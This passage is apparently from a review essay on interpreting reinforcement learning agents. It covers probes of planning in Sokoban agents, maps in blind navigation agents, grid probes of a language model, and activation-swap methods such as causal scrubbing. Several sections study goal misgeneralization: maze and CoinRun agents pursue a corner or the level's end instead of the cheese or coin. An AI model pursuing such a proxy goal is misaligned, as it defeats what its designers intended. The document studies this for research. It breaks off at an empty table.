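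An untrained copy of the network would be a better baseline than the raw observation, since the activations at one square already draw on a wide area of the board. The copy would have to process the boards the trained agent visited, with the trained agent's labels. If it chose its own moves, they would be close to random and there would be little to predict.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict only whether the agent would touch a square again, without the direction. Scores rose only mildly, which suggests the cell state contains the directions too. The researchers then tested whether the agent stores a list of upcoming moves. A probe with 10,240 weights received a layer's entire cell state and predicted the action one to ten steps ahead, but it did only slightly better than a probe given the raw observation. Bush and colleagues take this to falsify the idea that the agent plans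 by listing its moves. The result counts against a list in linear form, but the agent could store one in a form that a linear probe would miss.

### Predictions that improve while the agent waits

When Bush and colleagues drew the 1×1 probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. They call this set of arrows the agent's internal plan. In some hand-built levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until, a few ticks later, one path switched to a different target. In others, the arrows grew outward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. Because these examples were selected, they can suggest a search process but can't show how often it occurs.

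In a more systematic test, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and applied the probes after every tick. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, which means the cell state came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. The board did not change during this time, so new visual information can't account for the improvement.

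Extra computation also changed the agent's behavior. In one set of levels, a box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, two squares long, without waiting. With corridors of 14 squares, it needed three waiting steps to solve at least half. This would be expected if something had to spread along the corridor square by square before it could affect the first move, and the decoded arrows did extend backward from the far end during the wait.

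Bush and colleagues then looked at when these abilities appeared in training. They saved the agent every million time steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each version, because the agent's behaviour, and therefore the labels, had changed. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each version could solve only with five waiting steps. Versions with higher macro F1 gained more from waiting. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because many things improve together early in training. A closer comparison used the rise in macro F1 during the wait, and versions with a larger rise also tended to solve more extra levels.

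### Steering the agent with a probe's weights

None of this shows that the agent uses the quantities. To test that, the researchers added the probe's own weights to the cell state at square (x, y):

g(x, y) → g(x, y) + wₖ

This raises the probe's score for class k at that square. If the agent uses the quantity, it should act as though the square belonged to class k.

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. In one set, the agent had to walk to the boxes and targets, and in the other, it had to push a box to a target. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An attempt counted as a success only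 if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length.

| Layer changed | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

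The probe vectors clearly did better than the random ones, but random vectors sometimes worked too. In the third layer, the five random sets averaged a 27.8% success rate on agent routes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. A spread that wide means at least one set succeeded in more than 60% of the levels. Evidently, disturbing the squares of the short route can be enough to divert the agent, regardless of what the disturbance contains. The third-layer result for boxes is clearer because random vectors almost never worked there.

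Without the "never" vectors, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes, so the agent's walking seems to depend more on which squares it will avoid. Vectors that were too strong also failed, probably because they pushed the activations off-distribution.

Another experiment made the agent play better, which is harder to explain as disturbance. The researchers used 200 corridor levels like those above, none of which the agent solved without waiting. They added a vector for stepping into the corridor, a vector for pushing the near box out of the way, or both. The agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed. The effect depended on the layer, and a layer from which a quantity is easy to decode isn't necessarily the best place to change it. In layer 2, where the probes decode box pushes most accurately, the pushing vector did no better than random vectors, although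 the stepping vector was highly successful.

Similar results held for other networks trained on Sokoban, including one with 24 residual blocks and no memory. In that network, probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block and probes for agent steps until about the sixteenth, so the network may compute the pushes before the steps. Interventions on this network worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate.

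The result was weaker in Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts, where Bush and colleagues found little sign of agent approach direction. After some experimentation, they could decode a version that covered only the next 16 steps. The shorter horizon makes sense because ghosts keep forcing the agent to change route. But a good score is less surprising when several definitions are tried until one works, so the successful definition needs to be tested on another trained agent.

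### Agents that cannot see where they are

Unlike Sokoban agents, which can see the whole board, the agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans et al., 2023) sensed only their own motion. They had to reach a point given as a distance and direction from the start. Their network consisted of fully connected and recurrent layers, and nothing in its design favoured maps. The agents still reached the goal about 95% of the time in new environments, and their memory covered about 1,000 past steps.

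Wijmans and colleagues found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memory, along with neurons that detected collisions. No single observation contains the layout of the environment, so the network must have built up this information over time, and a successful decoder can't simply be reading it from the current observation. The memory might still contain only a record of the agent's path, which already implies that every square it crossed was free of walls. Walls the agent never touched, or shortcuts it never took, are a better test of whether the memory contains more than the path. The agents were observed taking shortcuts, which a stored path alone would not explain well.

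*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studied agents in ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid with food, water and predators. The agents could see only their nearby surroundings. Food grew in scattered patches that ran out and slowly refilled, so an agent had to remember patches it had left. After each death, it started again in a new arena. Agents without memory did not survive for long.

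The researchers decoded where the agent would be at least 50 to 100 steps later from its recurrent state, which they interpret as implicit planning. The results are harder to interpret because the decoder was itself a recurrent network and could do some of the predicting. Training also included an extra objective that required the agent to estimate its position relative to the centre of the arena, so decoding its current position would show little beyond success at that objective.

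Future position is the more interesting result because it was not part of the objective. But an agent's present position and recent path already help to predict where it will be in 50 steps, especially if it keeps returning to the same few patches. A decoder given only those two inputs would be the right baseline, and planning would have to explain any accuracy above it. The researchers also did the reverse, predicting the activity of single neurons from the agent's position to estimate how much of the network encodes position. This comes closer to finding individual units than a decoder that combines the whole state.

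### A language model on a visible grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The model received a text grid showing walls, open cells, its own position and a goal, and chose one move at a time. The researchers recorded activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Those tokens are the same for every grid, so any information about the layout in their activations must have come from earlier in the text. However, the prompt fully showed the goal, so the model did not need to remember it from an earlier turn or infer it.

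The probe took these activations and the coordinates (x, y) of one cell, and predicted whether that cell was agent, goal, wall, open or padding. Running it on every cell produced a map of the grid. An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units classified around 70% of cells correctly. On 11×11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

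That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. With activations h, a linear probe of this form gives class k the score

lₖ = wₖ · h + aₖx + bₖy + cₖ

Because the term wₖ · h is the same for every cell in a given grid, the activations can only raise the score for "goal" in all cells at once. Such a probe would fail to locate the goal even if the activations encoded its coordinates linearly. A better test would predict the goal's coordinates directly from h. When the researchers probed for a single number, the distance to the goal, the linear probe explained as much of the variation as the MLP or slightly more.

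The MLP probe recalled the goal cell in 83–99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but it also marked neighbouring cells as the goal. A probe that labels a 3×3 block around the goal has 100% recall but a precision of only one in nine, for an F1 of 0.2. The training method probably encouraged the probe to mark extra cells. A 15×15 grid has one goal among 225 cells, and the researchers repeated examples of rare classes until every class was equally common, so training penalised missing a goal much more than marking an extra cell. The single cell with the highest goal probability was on average less than two moves from the true goal, even on the largest grids. This supports the claim that the probe can locate the goal approximately, but not exactly.

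Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the decoded maps could explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that the model often acted sensibly on an imprecise representation of the grid. Some of that agreement must be due to chance, because a slightly displaced goal will make some wrong moves look right. Checking the same moves against maps with random errors of the same size would show how much. The real grid also accounted for more of the model's moves overall than the decoded map did.

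After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, but its next move became easier to decode. A small transformer used as a probe predicted that move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Random guessing among four moves would give 25%, but moves often continue in the same direction, so a baseline that used this pattern would probably score higher. Neither result shows that the model uses the decoded information, and replacing activations in any single tested layer changed none of its moves in 456 attempts.

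## Changing the environment to separate correlated quantities

A probe can score well on the wrong quantity if two quantities are correlated in the data, as the locations of the cheese and the corner are in the maze agent's training levels. Researchers therefore build levels that break the correlation, run the trained agent on them without further training, and check which quantity its moves and activations follow.

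*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines which levels can separate two goals by behaviour. The true goal might be reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. A maze whose cheese lies on the way to the corner is non-distinguishing, but it can still be useful for studying activations because the cheese and the corner are in different places, even though the best moves are the same.

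In an invented example, channel A always peaks at the cheese, and channel B always peaks at the top-right open square. Every maze fills the 25×25 grid, and to keep the counting simple, the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of its region, walls included. A peak counts as a match if it is within two squares of the cheese both horizontally and vertically. Channel B therefore matches only when the cheese is on one of the nine squares nearest the top-right corner.

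| Where the cheese can be | Channel A matches | Channel B matches |
|---|---|---|
| Top-right 3×3 squares | 100% | 100% |
| Top-right 5×5 squares | 100% | 36% |
| Anywhere in the grid | 100% | 1.4% |

If training used the 3×3 region, the two channels would look equally good on training mazes. With the 5×5 region, the counts differ, so a precise enough measurement could separate these idealised channels without new levels. Real peaks are less precise, because a channel's grid is coarser than the maze and its patterns can be displaced. If a researcher therefore counts distances of up to four squares as matches, channel B matches every time in the 5×5 region and 4% of the time when the cheese can be anywhere.

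Plotting the matches by cheese position is better than reporting only the average, because a channel might peak at the cheese inside the training region and at the corner otherwise, and its low average would make it look like a corner channel. It is also useful to keep the cheese in place and move the corner, which is possible because mazes vary in size. A channel that tracks the cheese should barely change.

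### When the maze agent goes to the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the 5×5 maze agent on mazes with a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 rollouts, so it neither followed the cheese reliably nor ignored it. The researchers then tried to predict the outcome from the maze's geometry.

They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of reaching the cheese as

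p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is a feature of the maze and each b is a fitted coefficient. A negative coefficient means a larger x goes with a lower probability. The fitting procedure penalised the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes unhelpful ones to zero.

All eleven candidate features were distances. For ten of them, the researchers measured five pairs of landmarks, such as the cheese and the decision square, both in a straight line and in steps along the maze. The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left of the grid. Always predicting that the mouse will reach the cheese is right 71.4% of the time, and only six features beat that individually. The best, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the training region, reached 77.5%. All six had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when these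 distances were larger.

The main analysis kept three features:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Together they gave an accuracy of 82.4%, averaged over ten random splits of the data, with over a third fewer errors than always predicting "cheese". Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts. The result rules out an agent that chooses at random regardless of the maze. But an agent with a single tendency to head for the corner, which nearby cheese can interrupt, would produce the same pattern.

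The three features came from a check for multicollinearity, which means that some features are nearly predictable from the others. The variance inflation factor measures this for each feature:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A feature's variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features explain. Mini and colleagues treat factors above 4 as a warning sign. For the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the 5×5 region, the factors were about 108, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.99. The two distances measure almost the same thing, so a regression can raise one coefficient and lower the other with little effect on its predictions. Even the signs of the coefficients may therefore be meaningless.

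To find which coefficients had reliable signs, the researchers refitted the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the coefficients of the three features listed above kept the same sign in every fit. They also report that these three signs stayed the same in 200 regressions on random subsets of the six features, and that their conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes.

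However, the published coefficients cast doubt on one of the three features, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Its coefficient is +0.523 in the regression with six features and −0.516 in the regression with three, so its sign depends on which other features are present, even if it is stable across splits of the data. Removing this feature from the final three also lowers accuracy only to 81.7%, compared with 81.9% for removing the number of steps and 75.9% for removing the distance from the cheese to the corner.

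Networks trained with other cheese regions give similar results for two of the features. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for regions from 3×3 to 15×15, with about 550 mazes for each network. They left out the 1×1 and 2×2 networks, which didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The coefficients for the number of steps and for the distance to the corner were negative in all thirteen networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the decision square was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Surprisingly, distance to the corner mattered even when the cheese had ranged over 15×15 squares in training. With only one network per region, the effect of the region can't be separated from that of the random start of training.

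These regressions don't show what caused the mouse's choices. In a forum comment, monte m, a member of the team, plotted the probability that the mouse finds the cheese against the cheese's offset from the corner. The probability depended clearly but non-linearly on the offset, but monte m noted that this isn't direct evidence of causality and that only large mazes can have large offsets. The mouse might therefore do badly because large mazes have more junctions where it can go wrong, and the regression would wrongly attribute the failures to distance from the corner.

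A regression also can't show which quantity the network computes. An optimal agent's decisions should depend only on the number of steps to the cheese, not on the straight-line distance. If straight-line distance does affect the mouse's decisions, perhaps the sight of nearby cheese attracts it whether or not a short path leads there. Mini and colleagues favour this explanation, but any other quantity correlated with straight-line distance would fit the data as well.

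Building matched mazes is a better way to test causes. Mini and colleagues show one pair with the same straight-line distances but a much longer path from the decision square to the cheese in one maze. The mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. A few hundred such pairs, each the same size and differing in only one distance, would separate the three features much more convincingly than a regression on random mazes.

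### Direction channels that follow the corner

The behavioural statistics don't show where in the network the corner takes priority over the cheese. In a forum post on the same agent, Betley looked at the last convolutional layer. He started with two mazes that differed by a single wall. The mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 differed greatly between the two mazes. Their sum over all squares was high when the path to the cheese led up and low otherwise, and the pattern held in rotated copies and in mazes of other sizes.

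At that stage, "the path to the cheese leads up" looks like a good label for the channel. Betley then compared mazes with the cheese inside the 5×5 training region to mazes with it elsewhere, keeping only cases where the mouse stood on a decision square and the channel's sum was above 30. When the cheese was inside the region, it was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was outside, the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases but usually missed it.

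Channel 73, which corresponds to moving right, gave nearly the same results:

| Cheese position | Cheese is to the right | Corner is to the right | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Outside the training region | 33% | 67% | 98% |

Channel 73 has the same relation to the mouse's next move in both rows, so the new mazes show that "go right" describes it better than "the cheese is to the right". The two labels were almost interchangeable on training mazes.

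Decision squares are closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, and Betley acknowledges that he didn't control for this. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore come from distance. Comparing mazes matched on these distances could remove that effect.

Betley also tested whether channel 121 influences the mouse. He put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 smaller mazes, where going up is seldom helpful, and set the channel to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. So the channel does push the mouse upward, and this push was often harmful in these mazes. In 3.5% of them, though, the mouse found the cheese before the change but not after.

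The channels that Mini and colleagues found halfway through the network still track the cheese when it is far from the corner, but the direction channels in the last convolutional layer often point to the corner. The network apparently still detects the cheese in these mazes, and something between the two layers gives the corner more influence on the chosen direction. Betley's experiments don't identify what does this, and they cover only two channels in detail. When he set sixteen important-looking channels to zero in one maze, the mouse's preferences changed a lot, but it would still have reached the cheese.

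### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun has a similar ambiguity, because the coin is always at the far right of the level. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the goal misgeneralization paper, reports that when the coin was in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent had learned to reach the end, which in training had been enough to collect the coin.

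This result seems to conflict with *Understanding RL Vision*, in which Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues found a feature that responded to coins and raised the critic's estimate. A network that valued the coin would be expected to collect it, not run past. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) first confirmed that the network from the earlier study also ignored displaced coins. They then applied that study's tools to levels with displaced coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they extracted features again, several contained coins, some mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none detected coins independently of their surroundings. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

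In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he objected that the analysis had used data from the altered levels to choose the directions in activation space, and had also computed attribution on frames from those levels.

The objection matters because the study's matrix factorization extracts only a few directions. If the coin contributes less to the critic's estimate on altered levels, the factorization may use those directions for other objects and leave out the coin direction, even if the network still has it and gives it some weight. Hilton proposed choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the altered ones.

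Hilton pointed out that if attribution to the coin direction dropped in that test, the early layers might be activating it less when the coin is in an unusual place, or the later layers might be giving the same activation less influence on the estimate. Recording each activation and its average gradient separately, instead of only their product, would help distinguish these cases. Only a drop in activation would mean that the network had become worse at detecting the coin.

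He also noted that the network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top left of the picture. The missing squares might therefore have caused part of any change in the features. A control would use Procgen levels with the coin in its usual place.

jbkjr and Langosco had clearer results when they plotted the critic's estimate over an episode. It rose much more as the agent approached the end wall than when it saw the coin. That was a single episode, but Koch and colleagues made a broader comparison when they revised their paper. Using 950 images from different stages of levels, they compared the critic's average estimate with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This avoids the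 problem of choosing directions altogether. It shows that the coin barely moves the critic's average output in these images, though it doesn't show whether some channel still detects the coin.

In the revised paper, Koch and colleagues also separate moving right from reaching the end wall, which coincide even when the coin moves. An agent that runs right until it hits the wall could be doing either, so they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, although the critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall. They conclude that the policy follows "move right" while the critic follows "reach the wall".

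This is good evidence that the two outputs had diverged, so attributions to the critic need not explain the agent's actions. It is weaker evidence about what the policy was seeking. In training, episodes ended when the agent collected the coin at the end of the level, so it had no experience of what to do after arriving. Even a policy that had learned to seek the wall might have kept pressing right once it got there.

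### How often training must separate the goals

Koch and colleagues also varied the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. A commenter on the forum post estimated that the agent ignored the coin about a third as often with 2% of such levels as with none. The minimax regret paper proves that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough.

If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average return is therefore at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one. For example, if 0.5% of levels are distinguishing and training only gets within 1% of the best return, the trained agent could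 be a pure corner-seeker.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports results from three small gridworlds. In one, where the proxy was a corner of the maze, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of levels separated the proxy from the intended goal. In another, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. The percentage needed evidently varies, so including a few exceptions in training does not ensure that an agent tracks the intended goal.

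The third gridworld is a version of the key-collecting task, where the two goals are collecting keys and opening chests. In the original version, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen and spent the rest of the episode there. That suggests a detector that responds to the picture of a key whether or not the agent can pick it up. Reversing the ratio of keys to chests separates the two goals without moving anything to an unusual place. In the gridworld version, ordinary training again needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the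 two goals.

The minimax regret paper's remedy is to change how often the agent sees each level. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret only on distinguishing levels, where the cheese and corner require different paths, so a program that selects high-regret levels will show it more of them. In the corner maze, all such methods worked when only 1% of the available levels were distinguishing. They were less reliable with keys and chests. One method estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved. This estimate was too low on levels with few chests, and the method did worse than ordinary training. When it used the exact best return, it worked at every nonzero percentage of distinguishing levels tested.

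These agents could be useful for finding channels as well as for preventing misgeneralization. The study maps the agent's return on 122 levels that have the same walls and starting square but different cheese positions. Researchers could record activations on these levels and map how closely each channel's peak follows the cheese. Comparing a corner-seeking agent with a cheese-seeking one of the same design would help explain the misgeneralization. If both have channels that follow the cheese everywhere, the difference must lie in how later layers use them. Varying the share of distinguishing levels would also provide evidence about the diversity hypothesis.

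### Colour, shape and the order of training

New levels can also separate visible properties of a goal object that coincide in training. Koch and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow gem, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always went to the star, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

An agent that chooses by colour rather than shape may be responding to only one colour channel, meaning the red, green or blue part of the input image. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and ran more than 10 million test episodes. They found that the agents learned to detect the goal through one channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Because yellow on a screen is red plus green, an agent that detects the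 goal through the green channel would respond to the yellow star and miss the red gem, without having any general concept of colour. "Prefers colour to shape" describes this agent's choice correctly but would be a poor label for the unit responsible.

A newer study, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found the opposite preference, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in 8×8 mazes, some with one goal throughout and others with a second goal after the first. They tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per environment. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Together with the yellow star example, this shows that a result for one pair of objects can depend heavily on their particular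 colours and shapes.

With so many pairs, Brown and Young could ask whether an agent's choices fit together. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score(A) − score(B))))

Under this model, an agent that usually prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. These agents had seen only one goal object at a time during training, so training did not require their choices to be consistent across pairs.

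After the second stage of training, agents also continued to value the first goal's features, even when the second goal lacked them. If the goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. The model assigns values to features such as "red" and "cross", and simulated training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. In an invented, simplified example, every feature starts at 0, all features learn at the same speed, and the target is 2. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A red diamond is then already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between "red" and "diamond". The final values are 1.5 for "red",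 1 for "cross" and 0.5 for "diamond", whereas training on the red diamond alone would have given "diamond" a value of 1. If the training order were reversed, "cross" and "diamond" would swap values.

The full model has ten such variables. It lets features differ in how quickly they gain value and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. To fit the models, Brown and Young added agents trained with irrelevant objects in the maze, for a total of 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Each agent also had only one random start.

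The ten variables summarise choices, and Brown and Young did not look for them in the activations. Their model predicts that an agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond will keep responding to crosses. A researcher could therefore search that agent for a channel that tracks crosses but has no use in the second stage. If such a channel exists, altering it should change the agent's choice between a cross and another shape.

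### What the learning objective makes a network ignore

To track a quantity, a unit's activation must also stay nearly the same when irrelevant things change. The changes a network ignores may depend on how it was trained. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two training algorithms on one branching labyrinth. DQN trains a network to estimate the return from each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO, which Koch and colleagues used for their maze and CoinRun agents, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The two networks were identical except for their output layers, and both solved the labyrinth.

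The study distinguishes positions that are equivalent under the symmetry of the task from positions that require the same action. In a 2×2 grid with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, the other two squares are equivalent by symmetry because they are mirror images. Each is one step from the goal, but the agent must go right from one and up from the other. In a larger maze, two squares at very different distances from the goal may both require a move to the right.

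Halvagal and colleagues recorded the activations at every position and compared them for each pair of positions. In the DQN network, symmetric positions had similar activations, but positions that merely shared a best action did not. The PPO network showed the reverse. This comparison is meaningful because the two groups of pairs overlapped little. Only 2.4% of pairs were symmetric, while 30% shared a best action. Most of the symmetric pairs (62%) also shared a best action, so symmetry could produce some of the similarity between same-action positions in the DQN network. But only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were symmetric, so symmetry can't explain the PPO result.

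DQN also reuses old experience, whereas PPO learns from moves the current policy has just made. To separate the effect of the data source from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a third network with deep SARSA, which estimates returns, as DQN does, but learns from current moves, as PPO does. Its activations grouped symmetric positions, as DQN's did, so the objective seems to matter more than the source of the data.

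Symmetry and expected return remain correlated, since symmetric positions are equally far from the goal. Halvagal and colleagues note that grouping positions by either one gives the same groups in this labyrinth. The DQN network might therefore encode expected return rather than symmetry itself. A labyrinth with many positions that have equal returns but aren't mirror images could separate the two. The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern in Pong and in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, where they could only use mirrored scenes as a partial substitute for the full symmetry.

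The PPO result fits Betley's direction channels, which come from a PPO-trained agent and follow its next move more closely than the position of the cheese. In Pong, too, PPO's grouping by action was strongest in the later layers. A search for goal positions in such an agent may therefore do better in the middle of the network than near the output. Mini and colleagues found their eleven channels in the middle. Repeating the similarity analysis on each layer of the maze agent would test this, if it compared pairs of mazes that share a cheese position but need different moves with pairs that need the same move but have different cheese positions.

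## Replacing activations with those from another environment

Moving the cheese in the picture changes the input to the whole network, so it can't show which channels pass the change on to the output. Activation resampling confines the change to chosen channels. Researchers run the network on maze A, but partway through they overwrite those channels with the values they took in maze B. The later layers finish the calculation from the mixture

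h(mixed) = (1 − D) · h(A) + D · h(B)

where D is 1 for activations in the chosen channels and 0 for all others.

Suppose the eleven channels that Mini and colleagues picked by eye encode only the position of the cheese. If the cheese is in the same place in mazes A and B, the swap should change nothing, even if the walls are very different. If the cheese is somewhere else in maze B, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved there, to the extent that it relies on these channels.

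### Swaps that should be harmless

The same-position prediction comes from a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis about a network as a list of activation swaps that should not affect the network's performance. For example, a network might receive three numbers and report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis might be that one activation depends only on whether the first number is greater than 3. This is true of both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing the activation from one input with the activation from the other should not affect performance. An activation that plays no part in the hypothesis can come from any input. The method works backward from the output, draws each activation at random from the inputs that the hypothesis permits, and makes all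 the swaps together.

Replacing a channel's activations with those from another environment keeps the values in the channel's usual range and removes only their connection to the current input. Setting the channel to zero is simpler, but the channel may rarely be zero, and the network may do badly for that reason alone.

Causal scrubbing can expose incomplete explanations. Redwood Research tested it on a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, using a scale on which the intact network scores 100% and shuffling the labels gives 0%. Two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%, and a more detailed one that combined them scored 72%. But one of the researchers later commented that he was "pretty confused" about how to interpret such numbers. It isn't clear how much of an explanation is right if it recovers 72% of the performance, and the same problem applies to the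 maze results.

A channel with the same activations in every maze would pass the same-position test while carrying no information about the cheese, so the different-position swap is needed as well. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind such tests.

### The most likely move at the decision square

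Mini and colleagues first measured how often a swap changed the network's most likely action at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the source maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If each maze supplied one case, that is 80 changes against 22, a gap far too large to be chance, so the position of the cheese in the source maze affects what the swap does.

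The 11% shows that something else matters too, but it is hard to say how much, because the most likely action can change after a tiny shift if two actions were almost tied, and stay the same after a large one if one action was far ahead. The test also doesn't compare these channels with others, so it doesn't show whether 40% is unusual for a set of eleven.

A changed action isn't necessarily a move toward the cheese's position in the source maze. In the examples that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse usually went to the substituted position if it was near the top-right corner. When the substituted position was in the bottom right, the mouse mostly headed for the top right instead. This network often ignores real cheese in such places, so that result doesn't count against the hypothesis. The right benchmark is therefore the network's behaviour in maze A with real cheese at the substituted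 position. The more closely the swap reproduces those action probabilities, the better the evidence that the channels act by carrying the position.

Measuring the size of a change in an agent's actions, but not its direction, can make a failed swap look successful. *STAGE* (2026) reports 100 swaps in OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, using activations from a prompt with a different target. The swaps changed the robot's actions by 1.135 units on average, nearly as much as the 1.290 units that separated the original actions from those for the other target. But the new actions were on average 1.344 units from the actions for the other target, slightly farther than the original actions were, and only 37% of the swaps moved the action closer.

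Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used a directional measure on several robot policies. They recorded activations during task A and inserted them while the robot faced the scene for task B. At each step they compared the resulting action a with the actions for the two tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a for task A) − cos(a, a for task B)

The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction, so a positive Δ means the robot is following the inserted task. One policy, π0.5, followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a test on a physical arm, the researchers also moved the object from its position in the recording, and the arm released its grip at the old position in all 50 attempts. Those activations evidently carried coordinates rather than the object's identity. But the swap overwrote two layers at every position from which the network generates movements,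 so the new scene had little chance to affect the result. The maze swap replaces only 11 of 128 channels, so it provides more information about where the position is stored.

### Action probabilities across the whole maze

In a separate experiment on 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured changes at every open square. For each maze A, the procedure was:

1. Put the mouse on each open square in turn and record the action probabilities.
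2. Generate one maze with random walls and the cheese in the same place as in A, and another with no restriction on where the cheese is.
3. Run the network on both new mazes and record the eleven channels.
4. Put the mouse on each open square of A again, and calculate the action probabilities with the channels replaced from each of the new mazes.
5. Measure how far the probabilities have moved from those in step 1, and average over the squares.

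They measured how much each swap changed the action probabilities by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If a swap moves 10 percentage points of probability from "right" to "up", the distance is 10%. As a control, they replaced eleven channels drawn at random from the other 117.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere | Difference |
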